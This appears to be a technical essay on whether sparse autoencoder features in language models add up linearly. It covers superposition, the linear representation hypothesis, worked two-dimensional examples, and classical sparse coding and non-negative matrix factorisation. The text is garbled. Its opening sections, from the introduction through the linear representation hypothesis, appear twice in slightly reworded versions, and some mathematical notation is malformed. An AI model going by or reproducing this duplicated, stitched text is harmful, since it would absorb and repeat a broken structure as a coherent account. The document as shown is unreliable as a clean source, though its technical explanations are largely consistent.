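# Do sparse autoencoder features satisfy the linear additive assumption of sparse coding?

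## What it means for features to add up

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a fixed set. Many of these vectors correspond to something a person can name, such as text in Arabic or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. This has made SAEs a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network computes in terms of its internal parts. Older methods, such as sparse coding and non-negative matrix factorisation, describe images and other data as sums of parts in much the same way.

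When a sparse autoencoder is trained on a neural network's states, the claim that its features "add up" can mean that the autoencoder's output is a sum, that the network's states are sums, that the autoencoder has found the terms of those sums, or that the features' effects on the network's behaviour are additive. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the others.

### From neurons to directions

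A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of $n$ numbers for each token. This list, called the activation, is a point in $n$-dimensional space, where $n is typically in the hundreds or thousands. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Some neurons respond to a single property of the input. For example, the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, contain neurons that detect curves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. More often, a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens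 and proper names.

The usual explanation is that the meaningful units are directions in the space, which need not line up with individual neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents, such as being in French. Its direction is a fixed pattern across all $n$ entries, which appears in the activation when the feature is present. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". If feature directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes, each neuron responds slightly to many features.

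Elhage and colleagues trace the odd angles to a shortage of room. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network that uses these can store more features than it has dimensions, and this is superposition. The price is interference. Suppose the activation is $x = \sum_j s_j a_j$, where $a_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, with length 1, and $s_j$ is the feature's strength. Projecting $x$ onto $a_i$ to read feature $i$ gives

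$$\langle a_i, x\rangle = s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} s_j \langle a_i, a_j\rangle .$$

Every other active feature contributes to the reading in proportion to its overlap with $a_i$. If few features are active at once, most of the $s_j$ are zero and this interference can stay small.

Training can produce superposition, at least in a tiny network. Elhage and colleagues generated artificial feature values, each zero with a set probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, and trained a network to compress them into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. With two dimensions and five features that were always active, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were rarer, it kept more of them, at angles that were no longer perpendicular. A version without a ReLU (the operation that sets negative numbers to zero) at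 its output never kept more features than it had dimensions. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real language models.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) showed in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at a time, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice to store all $m$ as a sum and to read each one back by a linear projection with bounded error. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also proved that linear reading needs nearly that many dimensions, whereas a non-linear decoder needs only on the order of $k \log(m/k)$. So a network could store features as a sum without making them all readable by projection. Linear reading works if the direction used to read each feature is nearly perpendicular to the directions that store the others, even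 if the storage directions are not nearly perpendicular to each other.

If superposition is real, any complete list of feature directions has more than $n$ entries. Such a list is an overcomplete dictionary, and an SAE learns a candidate for it.

### The equation of a sparse autoencoder

The SAE approximates each activation $x$ by

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0, \quad \text{most } z_i = 0 .$$

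Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $b$ is a vector that is the same for every input. The vectors $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the atoms, and together they form the dictionary. Training fixes the atoms, so only the coefficient $z_i$, the weight of atom $i$ in the sum, varies from token to token. A latent is one hidden unit of the SAE, with its own coefficient and atom. Much of the literature calls latents "features", but here a feature is a property of the input, whereas a latent is part of the SAE. Using one word for both hides the open question of whether a given latent matches a feature.

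The dictionary is usually several times overcomplete. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) puts $m$ at 8 to 28 times $n$ for the smallest models in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2. Training adjusts the atoms and the encoder, which computes the coefficients from $x$, to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while a penalty or cap keeps most coefficients at zero. Without the penalty or cap, many different dictionaries would reconstruct the activations equally well, and there would be no reason to prefer any one of them.

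### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, the equation also describes the network. As Elhage and colleagues stated it, each feature has a direction, and the network represents several features at once by adding their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The features can be complicated non-linear functions of the text, since only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

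Chris Olah, one of that paper's authors, later decided that the definition combined two ideas. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he separated the claim that each feature is one-dimensional from the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and kept the name only for the second. Linearity consists of two properties. Composition as addition means that if $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ represent two features, $v(A) + v(B)$ represents both together. Intensity as scaling means that feature $A$ at $t$ times the strength has the vector $t\,v(A)$. A feature may therefore occupy several dimensions, provided that it adds and scales. Olah expected most interpretability work to survive the discovery of multidimensional features with little change, but thought a failure of linearity would send it "back to the drawing board".

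Neither property implies that only a few features are active at a time. Garg and colleagues treat sparsity as a further assumption, while *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) includes both sparsity and an overcomplete dictionary in the hypothesis itself. Lee and colleagues point out that with unlimited atoms the hypothesis is trivially true, since each input can have its own atom and a code with a single non-zero entry. A test of the hypothesis therefore needs either a cap on the number of directions or a list of features fixed beforehand.

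Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak form of the linearity assumption, in which some or many of the features a network uses are linear directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. Smith accepts the weak form and doubts the strong one. Finding many linear features does not show that a network uses nothing else. A network might also have an ability that no direction encodes. For example, a chess program could move its knights legally using many circuits and heuristics, none of which represents the rule. Smith also separates both forms from the assumption that each direction has a single meaning a person could recognise. A direction could encode a loop counter in some internal procedure and correspond to nothing in the text.

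Smith wrote in a later review of the essay that "is wrong" would have been the better title. Smith also acknowledged that the secure finding is only that researchers can often find a linear direction for something, and that the weak form goes somewhat beyond this. Lee and colleagues call the strong form widely disproved, which seems to me too hasty a conclusion to draw from the two works they cite.

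## What it means for features to add up

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a fixed set. Many of these vectors correspond to something a person can name, such as text in Arabic or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. This has made SAEs a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network computes in terms of its internal parts. Two older methods, sparse coding and non-negative matrix factorisation, similarly describe images and other data as sums of parts.

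When the data are the states of a neural network, the statement that features "add up" can mean that the autoencoder's output is a sum, that the network's own states are sums, that the autoencoder has found the terms of those sums, or that the features' effects on the network's behaviour are additive. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

### From neurons to directions

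A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of $n$ numbers for each token, where $n$ is typically in the hundreds or thousands. This list is called the activation, and it is a point in $n$-dimensional space. In some layers, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron. Some neurons respond to one property of the input, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and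 proper names.

The usual explanation is that the meaningful units are directions in the space, which need not line up with the neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents, such as being in French. Its direction is a fixed pattern across all $n$ entries of the activation, and this pattern appears when the feature is present. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". If feature directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes, each neuron responds slightly to many features.

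Elhage and colleagues trace this to a shortage of room. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network that uses these can store more features than it has dimensions, and this is superposition. The price is interference. Suppose the activation is $x = \sum_j s_j a_j$, where $a_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, with length 1, and $s_j$ is the feature's strength. Projecting $x$ onto $a_i$ to read feature $i$ gives

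$$\langle a_i, x\rangle = s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} s_j \langle a_i, a_j\rangle .$$

Every other active feature adds interference to the reading in proportion to its overlap with $a_i$. If few features are active at once, most of the $s_j$ are zero and the interference can stay small.

Training can produce this arrangement, at least in a tiny network. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress artificial feature values into fewer dimensions and then restore them. Each value was zero with a set probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. With five dense features and two dimensions, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were more often zero, it kept more of them, at angles that were no longer perpendicular. A version without a ReLU (the operation that sets negative numbers to zero) at its output never kept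 the extra features. The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved bounds on the number of dimensions needed to store features as a sum and read them back. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at a time, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store all $m$ and read each one by a linear projection with bounded error. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also proved that linear reading needs nearly that many dimensions, whereas a non-linear decoder needs only on the order of $k \log(m/k)$. A network could therefore store features as a sum without making them all readable by projection.

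If superposition is real, a complete list of feature directions has more than $n$ entries. Such a list is called an overcomplete dictionary, and training an SAE produces a candidate dictionary.

### The equation of a sparse autoencoder

The SAE approximates each activation $x$ by

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0, \quad \text{most } z_i = 0 .$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $b$ is a constant vector, the same for every input. The vectors $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the atoms, and together they form the dictionary. Training sets them once, after which they stay the same for every input. What changes is the coefficient $z_i$, the weight with which atom $i$ enters the sum for this particular token. One hidden unit of the SAE, with its own coefficient and its own atom, is a latent. A latent is a part of the SAE and a feature is a property of the input, so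 it is an open question in each case whether the one matches the other. (Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which hides the question.)

The dictionary is usually overcomplete, with $m$ several times $n$. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) puts $m$ at 8 to 28 times $n$ for the 2-billion-parameter model in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2. Training adjusts the atoms and the encoder, which computes the coefficients from $x$, to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while a penalty or cap keeps most coefficients at zero. Without the penalty or cap, many different dictionaries would reconstruct the activations equally well, and there would be little reason to take any one of them seriously.

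### The linear representation hypothesis

Under the linear representation hypothesis, an equation of this form also describes the network. In Elhage and colleagues' formulation, each feature has a direction, and the network represents several features at once as the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear, so the features themselves can be complicated non-linear functions of the text.

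Chris Olah, who co-wrote that paper, later decided that the definition combined the idea that each feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He separated the two in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and kept the name for the second, which consists of two properties. Composition as addition means that if $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ represent two features, then $v(A) + v(B)$ represents both together. Intensity as scaling means that a feature at $t$ times the strength has the vector $t\,v(A)$. Under this definition, a feature can occupy several dimensions as long as it adds and scales in these ways. Olah expected that most interpretability work would need little change if multidimensional features were found, but thought a failure of linearity would send it "back to the drawing board".

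Neither property implies that only a few features are active at a time. Garg and colleagues treat this sparsity as a further assumption, while *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) includes both sparsity and an overcomplete dictionary in the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues point out that with unlimited atoms the hypothesis is trivially true, since each input can have its own atom and a code with a single non-zero entry. A test therefore needs either a cap on the number of atoms or a list of features fixed beforehand.

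Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features that a network uses are linear directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. Smith accepts the weak form and doubts the strong one. Finding linear features, however many, does not show that the network uses nothing else. A network might also have an ability that no direction encodes. For example, a chess program could move its knights legally through a collection of circuits and heuristics, none of which represents the rule. Smith also separates both forms from the assumption that each direction has a single meaning a person could recognise. A loop counter inside an internal procedure could have its own direction but correspond to nothing in the text.

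In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been the better title. Smith also qualified the support for the weak form, writing that the form as stated goes somewhat beyond the fairly uncontroversial finding that researchers can often find a linear direction for something. Lee and colleagues call the strong form widely disproved, but the two works they cite are not enough to show this. One is Smith's essay, which offers an argument rather than an experiment, and the other concerns multidimensional features, which Olah's definition allows.

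### Four claims and a small example

*Additive reconstruction* is the claim that the SAE's output has the form $b + \sum_i z_i d_i$. The decoder's architecture guarantees this, even if the SAE's weights are random.

*Additive activations* is the claim that every activation in the network equals $c + \sum_j s_j a_j$ plus small noise, where the constant $c$ and the directions $a_j$ are the same for all inputs, and only a few strengths $s_j$ are above zero for any one input. This claim combines the linear representation hypothesis with sparsity.

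*Recovered terms* is the claim that the SAE's sum has the same terms as the network's sum, meaning that for each feature $j$ there is a latent whose atom points along $a_j$ and whose coefficient rises and falls with $s_j$. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) says that if the hypothesis holds, finding the directions and coefficients is a dictionary learning problem. Training may not solve this problem. Zhao notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

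*Additive effects* concerns the layers that come afterwards. Let $y$ be some output of the network, such as the score it gives to a particular next word. The claim is that for features $A$ and $B$

$$y(A, B) - y(\text{neither}) = \big[y(A) - y(\text{neither})\big] + \big[y(B) - y(\text{neither})\big],$$

and likewise for larger groups. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) observes that a linear decoder does not settle this, because later computation can make the effects of features reinforce or suppress one another.

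Two-dimensional activations are enough to distinguish the claims. Suppose two features, "French" and "question", are each either present or absent, and a network produces the activations below. The SAE has $b = (0, 0)$ and three atoms, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. Its encoder projects the activation onto each atom and sets negative results to zero.

| Input | Activation | Coefficients $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ | Reconstruction |
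|---|---|---|---|
| English statement | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| French statement | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| English question | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| French question | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.6, −0.8) |

Additive reconstruction holds, with no error at all and never more than one active latent. By the usual measures this is an ideal SAE.

The activations are not additive. The first three rows fix the constant at (0, 0), the French direction at (1, 0) and the question direction at (0, 1), so a French question would have to lie at (1, 1). It lies 2.4 units from that point, and no positive amounts of the two directions add up to it. The latents also don't recover the terms of a sum, because there is no true sum to recover. Latent 1 is zero on French questions, which latent 3 represents instead, so no latent tracks French.

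The effect of adding two features together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the next layer computes $y = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two entries of the activation. For the English statement, $y = 0$. Adding either $d_1$ or $d_2$ alone leaves $y$ at 0. Adding both moves the activation to (1, 1) and raises $y$ to 1, although their separate effects sum to 0.

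One could keep activations additive by treating "French question" as a separate feature. That is a step towards the trivial case of one atom per input. It adds few atoms here, but with twenty yes-or-no properties it could take about a million atoms instead of twenty.

The failures are also independent of each other. If we move the French question to (1, 1), additive activations holds exactly, but an SAE with (0.71, 0.71) as its third atom can still reconstruct every row with one active latent. The true dictionary needs two for the French question, so the wrong dictionary scores better on an objective that penalises active latents. Smith describes the same problem with three colours and three shapes, where an SAE with spare latents could learn nine atoms, one for each coloured shape, instead of the six true ones. Even if the SAE found the true dictionary, $y$ would still be 0 for each feature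 alone and 1 for the pair.

### Which uses rest on which claim

The least demanding use is reading a single latent, for example to flag French text. This requires recovered terms only for that latent, and a researcher can check it against labelled text without settling whether the rest of the activation is a sum. Researchers at Anthropic distinguish specificity (whether the concept is present when the latent is active) from sensitivity (whether the latent is active when the concept is present), and report that sensitivity has been harder to measure. Latent 1 in the table has perfect specificity for French but imperfect sensitivity, because it misses every French question.

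Listing a network's features, for example to check each one for danger, requires much more. The terms must be recovered across the whole dictionary, and the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis must hold, since a list of directions leaves out anything the network does not store as a direction. Estimates of the list's length rely on the same assumption. Olah noted that an SAE with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model, Claude, also knew of small coffee shops there, and inferred that at least a hundred times as many features must remain to be found. Smith objects that this kind of inference works only if a network needs a direction for everything it knows.

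Circuit tracing follows how latents in one layer influence latents in the next and finally the output. The latents must be recovered terms, because otherwise the nodes of the circuit are not variables that the network uses. If the explanation also assigns each latent its own share of the output, the latents' effects must be additive.

In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of an atom to the activation to change what the model does. Steering with one atom at one strength hardly depends on any of the claims about the network, because the researcher can test whether it works. But predicting the combined effect of two atoms from separate trials of each requires their effects to add. In the example, those trials would have shown no change in $y$ from either atom.

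## Sparse coding and non-negative matrix factorisation

In the 1990s, before sparse autoencoders existed, vision scientists and statisticians were already fitting the sum that defines them to photographs, faces and text. Both methods below estimate the atoms and coefficients from the data vectors alone. Many combinations of atoms and coefficients fit equally well, so each method adds a restriction. Sparse coding keeps the number of active atoms low, and non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative values in both the atoms and the coefficients.

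### The sparse coding objective

Sparse coding with a learned dictionary dates from 1996, when Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, orientation and scale. They tested the proposal that such responses follow if a code for natural scenes keeps few units active at a time. Their model treats a small image patch $x$, written as a list of pixel values, as a weighted sum of atoms plus noise:

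$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i + \varepsilon = Dz + \varepsilon .$$

The columns of $D$ are the atoms, and $z$ is the list of coefficients, which here can have either sign. To fit the model, they minimised

$$E = \lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(z_i) .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, weighted by $\lambda$, and the function $S$ gives a smaller penalty when activity is concentrated in one coefficient than when it is spread over several. Olshausen and Field tried $|z|$, $\log(1+z^2)$ and $-e^{-z^2}$ for $S$ and got similar results with all three.

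Fitting alternates between two steps. With the atoms fixed, the first step searches for the coefficients that minimise $E$ for each patch. (A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single pass through an encoder, at a cost known as the amortisation gap.) With the coefficients fixed, the second step moves each atom slightly to reduce the remaining error:

$$d_i \leftarrow d_i + \eta \,\langle z_i\,(x - Dz)\rangle ,$$

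where $\eta$ is a small step size and the angle brackets stand for an average over patches. An atom therefore changes only because of patches in which it is active. The atoms also need a fixed length. In *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996), Olshausen points out that they would otherwise grow without bound, since doubling an atom and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged and lowers the penalty.

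Olshausen and Field first tested the procedure on artificial images built as sparse sums of single pixels, gratings, or overlapping Gabor functions (small striped patches that fade towards the edge). In each case, the learned atoms matched the ones used to build the images. They then trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the atoms were localised and oriented, much like the patterns that drive cortical cells, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. Unlike the artificial images, the photographs had no known terms to compare with the learned atoms, so this second result shows only that short sums of edge-like atoms describe the photographs fairly well.

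The 192 atoms were fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch, but the method also allows overcomplete dictionaries. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) notes that the map from input to code is then no longer purely linear, because only the atoms needed for a given input become active. With the earlier atoms $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$, $S(z) = |z|$ and a small $\lambda$, the code for the point $(1, 0)$ uses the first atom and the code for $(0, 1)$ uses the second. The code for their sum, $(1, 1)$, uses only the third, because one coefficient of 1.41 has a smaller penalty than two coefficients of 1. So the reconstruction is linear in the coefficients, but the code for a sum of inputs can differ from the sum of their codes.

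### Where the L1 penalty comes from

The penalty corresponds to an assumption about how the data arose. Olshausen worked this out for a general $S$, and the choice $S(z) = |z|$ gives the L1 penalty. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, so that

$$p(x \mid z) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - Dz\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose also that each coefficient comes independently from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Because of the independence, the joint probability is a product:

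$$p(z) = \prod_i \frac{\beta}{2}\, e^{-\beta |z_i|} .$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(z \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$. Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives

$$-2\sigma^2 \log p(z \mid x) = \lVert x - Dz\rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2\beta \sum_i |z_i| + \text{constant}.$$

The most probable code therefore minimises squared error plus $\lambda$ times the L1 norm, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. The penalty should be larger when the data are noisier or the coefficients stay closer to zero. If the coefficients cannot be negative, replacing the Laplace distribution with an exponential gives the same penalty.

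Independence is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. Under this prior, learning that a text is in French would not change the odds that it mentions Paris. Olshausen doubted that natural images have an independent linear code and suggested a prior that includes dependencies between pairs of coefficients. The Laplace distribution is also an odd model of sparsity, because a number drawn from it is practically never exactly zero. The exact zeros in an L1 code come from picking the most probable code.

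### Shrinkage

L0, the number of non-zero coefficients, is a more direct measure of sparsity. Minimising squared error with an L0 penalty means choosing the best subset of atoms. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) explains that this problem is NP-hard in general and can only be solved approximately with more than about thirty atoms. The L1 penalty avoids this difficulty by making the objective convex for a fixed dictionary, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

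Mairal and colleagues describe the penalty as a force that pulls each coefficient towards zero. With a squared penalty, $z^2$, the force fades as the coefficient gets smaller, so coefficients shrink without reaching zero. The L1 force is equally strong at every size, which is enough to bring weak coefficients all the way to zero. It also pulls on the strong ones. Suppose there is one atom of length 1, the data point lies along it at $x = 1$, and $\lambda = 0.2$. The objective is

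$$(1 - z)^2 + 0.2\,|z| .$$

For positive $z$, the slope of the loss is $-2(1 - z) + 0.2$, which is zero at $z = 0.9$. At that point the error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a total of 0.19. At the correct coefficient, $z = 1$, the total is 0.20.

For any $x$ and $\lambda$, the minimum in this one-atom problem is

$$T_{\lambda/2}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\max\!\left(|x| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right),$$

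an operation known as soft thresholding. The threshold of $\lambda/2$ is the one given by Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*. Mairal and colleagues put a factor of ½ before the squared error, so their threshold is $\lambda$. An L0 penalty at the same price leads to hard thresholding, which keeps $x$ unchanged if $x^2 > \lambda$ and otherwise sets it to zero. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the two penalties give these coefficients:

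| $x$ | L1 penalty | L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2 |

The L1 penalty makes every active coefficient 0.1 too small, which is a tenth of the true value at $x = 1$ and a third at $x = 0.3$. This bias is called shrinkage, and it remains even when the atoms are exactly right. A coefficient can therefore increase with the strength of a feature without being equal to it.

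### One step of iterative soft thresholding

If several atoms overlap, no such formula gives the whole code, because the best value of each coefficient depends on the others. Daubechies and colleagues proved that repeating a simple step converges to a minimum of the L1 objective. In the notation used here, the step is

$$z \leftarrow T_{\lambda/(2C)}\!\left( z + \tfrac{1}{C} D^{\top}(x - Dz) \right),$$

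where $C$ is any number larger than the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$. The step computes what the current sum leaves unexplained, projects this residual onto every atom, adds a fraction of the result to the coefficients, and soft-thresholds them.

Take $x = (1, 0)$, the atoms $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and $\lambda = 0.2$. The largest eigenvalue is 1.6, so $C = 2$ is large enough, and the threshold is 0.05. At the starting point $z = (0, 0)$, the residual is $x$. Its projections onto the atoms are 1 and 0.6. Dividing these by $C$ gives 0.5 and 0.3, and subtracting the threshold from each gives $z = (0.45, 0.25)$.

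The second atom has a coefficient at this point only because it overlaps with the first. The next step accounts for this overlap. The current sum is $(0.6, 0.2)$, so the residual is $(0.4, -0.2)$. The residual's projections onto the two atoms are 0.4 and 0.08, and the new code is $(0.6, 0.24)$. After that, the first coefficient keeps rising and the second keeps falling until it reaches zero at the tenth step. The first approaches 0.9, the shrunken value from the one-atom example.

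### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) restricts the signs of the numbers instead of counting the active atoms. The data points are the columns of a matrix $V$ with no negative entries, and the aim is to find

$$V \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\quad H \ge 0 .$$

Each column of $W$ is an atom, and each column of $H$ holds the coefficients for one data point. Every data point is again a weighted sum of atoms, but all entries of $W$ and $H$ are non-negative. There are usually far fewer atoms than dimensions, so the dictionary is not overcomplete.

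Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed two ways of fitting the model. One minimises the squared error and the other a generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that suits counts. For the squared error, the updates are

$$H \leftarrow H \circ \frac{W^\top V}{W^\top W H}, \qquad W \leftarrow W \circ \frac{V H^\top}{W H H^\top},$$

where $\circ$ and the fraction bar stand for multiplication and division entry by entry. In the first update, the numerator is the match between each atom and the data, and the denominator is the match between the atom and the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction falls short, the ratio is above 1 and the coefficient grows. For example, with a single atom $(1, 1)$, a data point $(3, 1)$ and a starting coefficient of 1, the ratio is 4/2, so the coefficient becomes 2, which is the best fit.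 Multiplying by non-negative ratios can never change a sign. Lee and Seung proved that both algorithms converge monotonically, so the error does not rise from one update to the next. The result can still be a local minimum that depends on the starting values.

In 1999, the same two researchers used NMF to fit 49 atoms to 2,429 images of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels. The atoms looked like mouths, noses and other parts of a face. Principal component analysis, which allows negative numbers in both factors, produced atoms that resembled distorted whole faces. Vector quantisation, which uses exactly one atom per image, produced whole-face prototypes.

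The difference arises because atoms in NMF cannot cancel each other. In principal component analysis, an atom can add a moustache to a face that has none, because another atom can subtract it. In NMF, whatever an atom adds to a pixel stays there. An atom that many faces share can therefore contain only what those faces have in common, which favours atoms that are zero over most of the image. Non-negativity does not guarantee this result, and Lee and Seung did not claim that it would be enough for objects seen from very different angles or with many moving parts.

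### Non-negative coefficients and signed atoms

Hoyer's non-negative sparse coding combines the two methods by adding an L1 penalty on $H$ to the NMF objective. All entries remain non-negative, so the argument against cancellation still applies. Ding, Li and Jordan's semi-non-negative factorisation requires only the coefficients to be non-negative and lets the data and the atoms have either sign. It resembles k-means clustering, except that a data point can be a non-negative mixture of several cluster centres instead of belonging to just one.

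An SAE has this second pattern of signs. Its input activations usually contain both positive and negative numbers, so its atoms do too, while its encoder keeps the coefficients at zero or above. Among classical methods, an SAE is therefore closest to a semi-non-negative factorisation with a sparsity constraint and more atoms than dimensions. It differs in the added constant $b$ and in how its encoder computes the coefficients.

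The comparison with NMF can therefore mislead, because an SAE's atoms can have negative entries. For example, the atoms $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, each with a coefficient of 1, add up to $(2, 0)$, so the second entries cancel even though both coefficients are positive. An SAE's atom can contain something that does not belong in a particular activation, as long as another active atom removes it. This cannot happen in NMF, where the atoms are also non-negative, so the argument that additive codes yield parts does not carry over to signed atoms.

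With an overcomplete dictionary, requiring non-negative coefficients might not restrict which vectors the sum can represent. For example, a dictionary can have $2n$ atoms, one in the positive and one in the negative direction along each of the $n$ axes. Any vector can then be written exactly as a sum of these atoms with non-negative coefficients, at most $n$ of which are above zero. If we can learn anything about the structure of the data from such a code, it's because the code is sparse.

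### Data that add and data that do not

Sparse coding and non-negative matrix factorisation represent any data of the right kind as a sum, even if the data were not formed by adding components. Whether they were depends on how the data arose, and for some ordinary data the answer is known.

Sound waves add almost exactly at ordinary loudness. If a piano and a singer perform together, the waveform at the microphone is the sum of the waveforms each would produce alone. But waveforms take negative values, so NMF is usually applied to a spectrogram, which gives the magnitude of each frequency at each moment. Unlike waveforms, magnitudes add only approximately. If both sources have magnitude 1 at some frequency, the mixture can have any magnitude from 0 to 2, depending on how the peaks of the two waves line up. If the magnitudes are 1 and 0.1, the mixture lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the sum of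 1.1 is off by at most 0.2. The additive model therefore works well when one source is much stronger than the others at most frequencies and moments.

Word counts are also close to additive. If one part of an article is about courts and the other is about the presidency, the article's word counts are the sum of the counts in the two parts. Lee and Seung fitted NMF to encyclopedia articles, and the NMF code for the entry on the US Constitution combined an atom containing "supreme" and "court" with one containing "president" and "congress".

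Images are only partly additive. Light from two lamps adds, so a photograph taken with both lamps on is the sum of two photographs taken with one lamp each, if the camera records brightness linearly. But an object hides what is behind it, so its brightness replaces the background's instead of adding to it. A cup of brightness 0.3 in front of a wall of brightness 0.8 gives pixels of 0.3, not 1.1. The cup would have to contribute −0.5 in front of this wall and +0.2 in front of a wall of brightness 0.1, so no fixed atom for the cup works with both walls.

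Olshausen and Field's code left an error of only 10% of the variance on photographs of natural scenes, even though these are full of occlusion. This may be partly because an edge-like atom can describe the boundary between two surfaces without describing either surface as an object. A sparse sum can therefore fit data well even if the process that produced the data was not additive, just as the SAE in the French-question example had no error on activations that were not additive.

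### When the terms are unique

Even when the data are sparse sums, a method can recover their terms only if no other sparse sum fits equally well. In sparse coding, this raises two questions: whether the coefficients are unique when the atoms are given, and whether the atoms themselves are unique.

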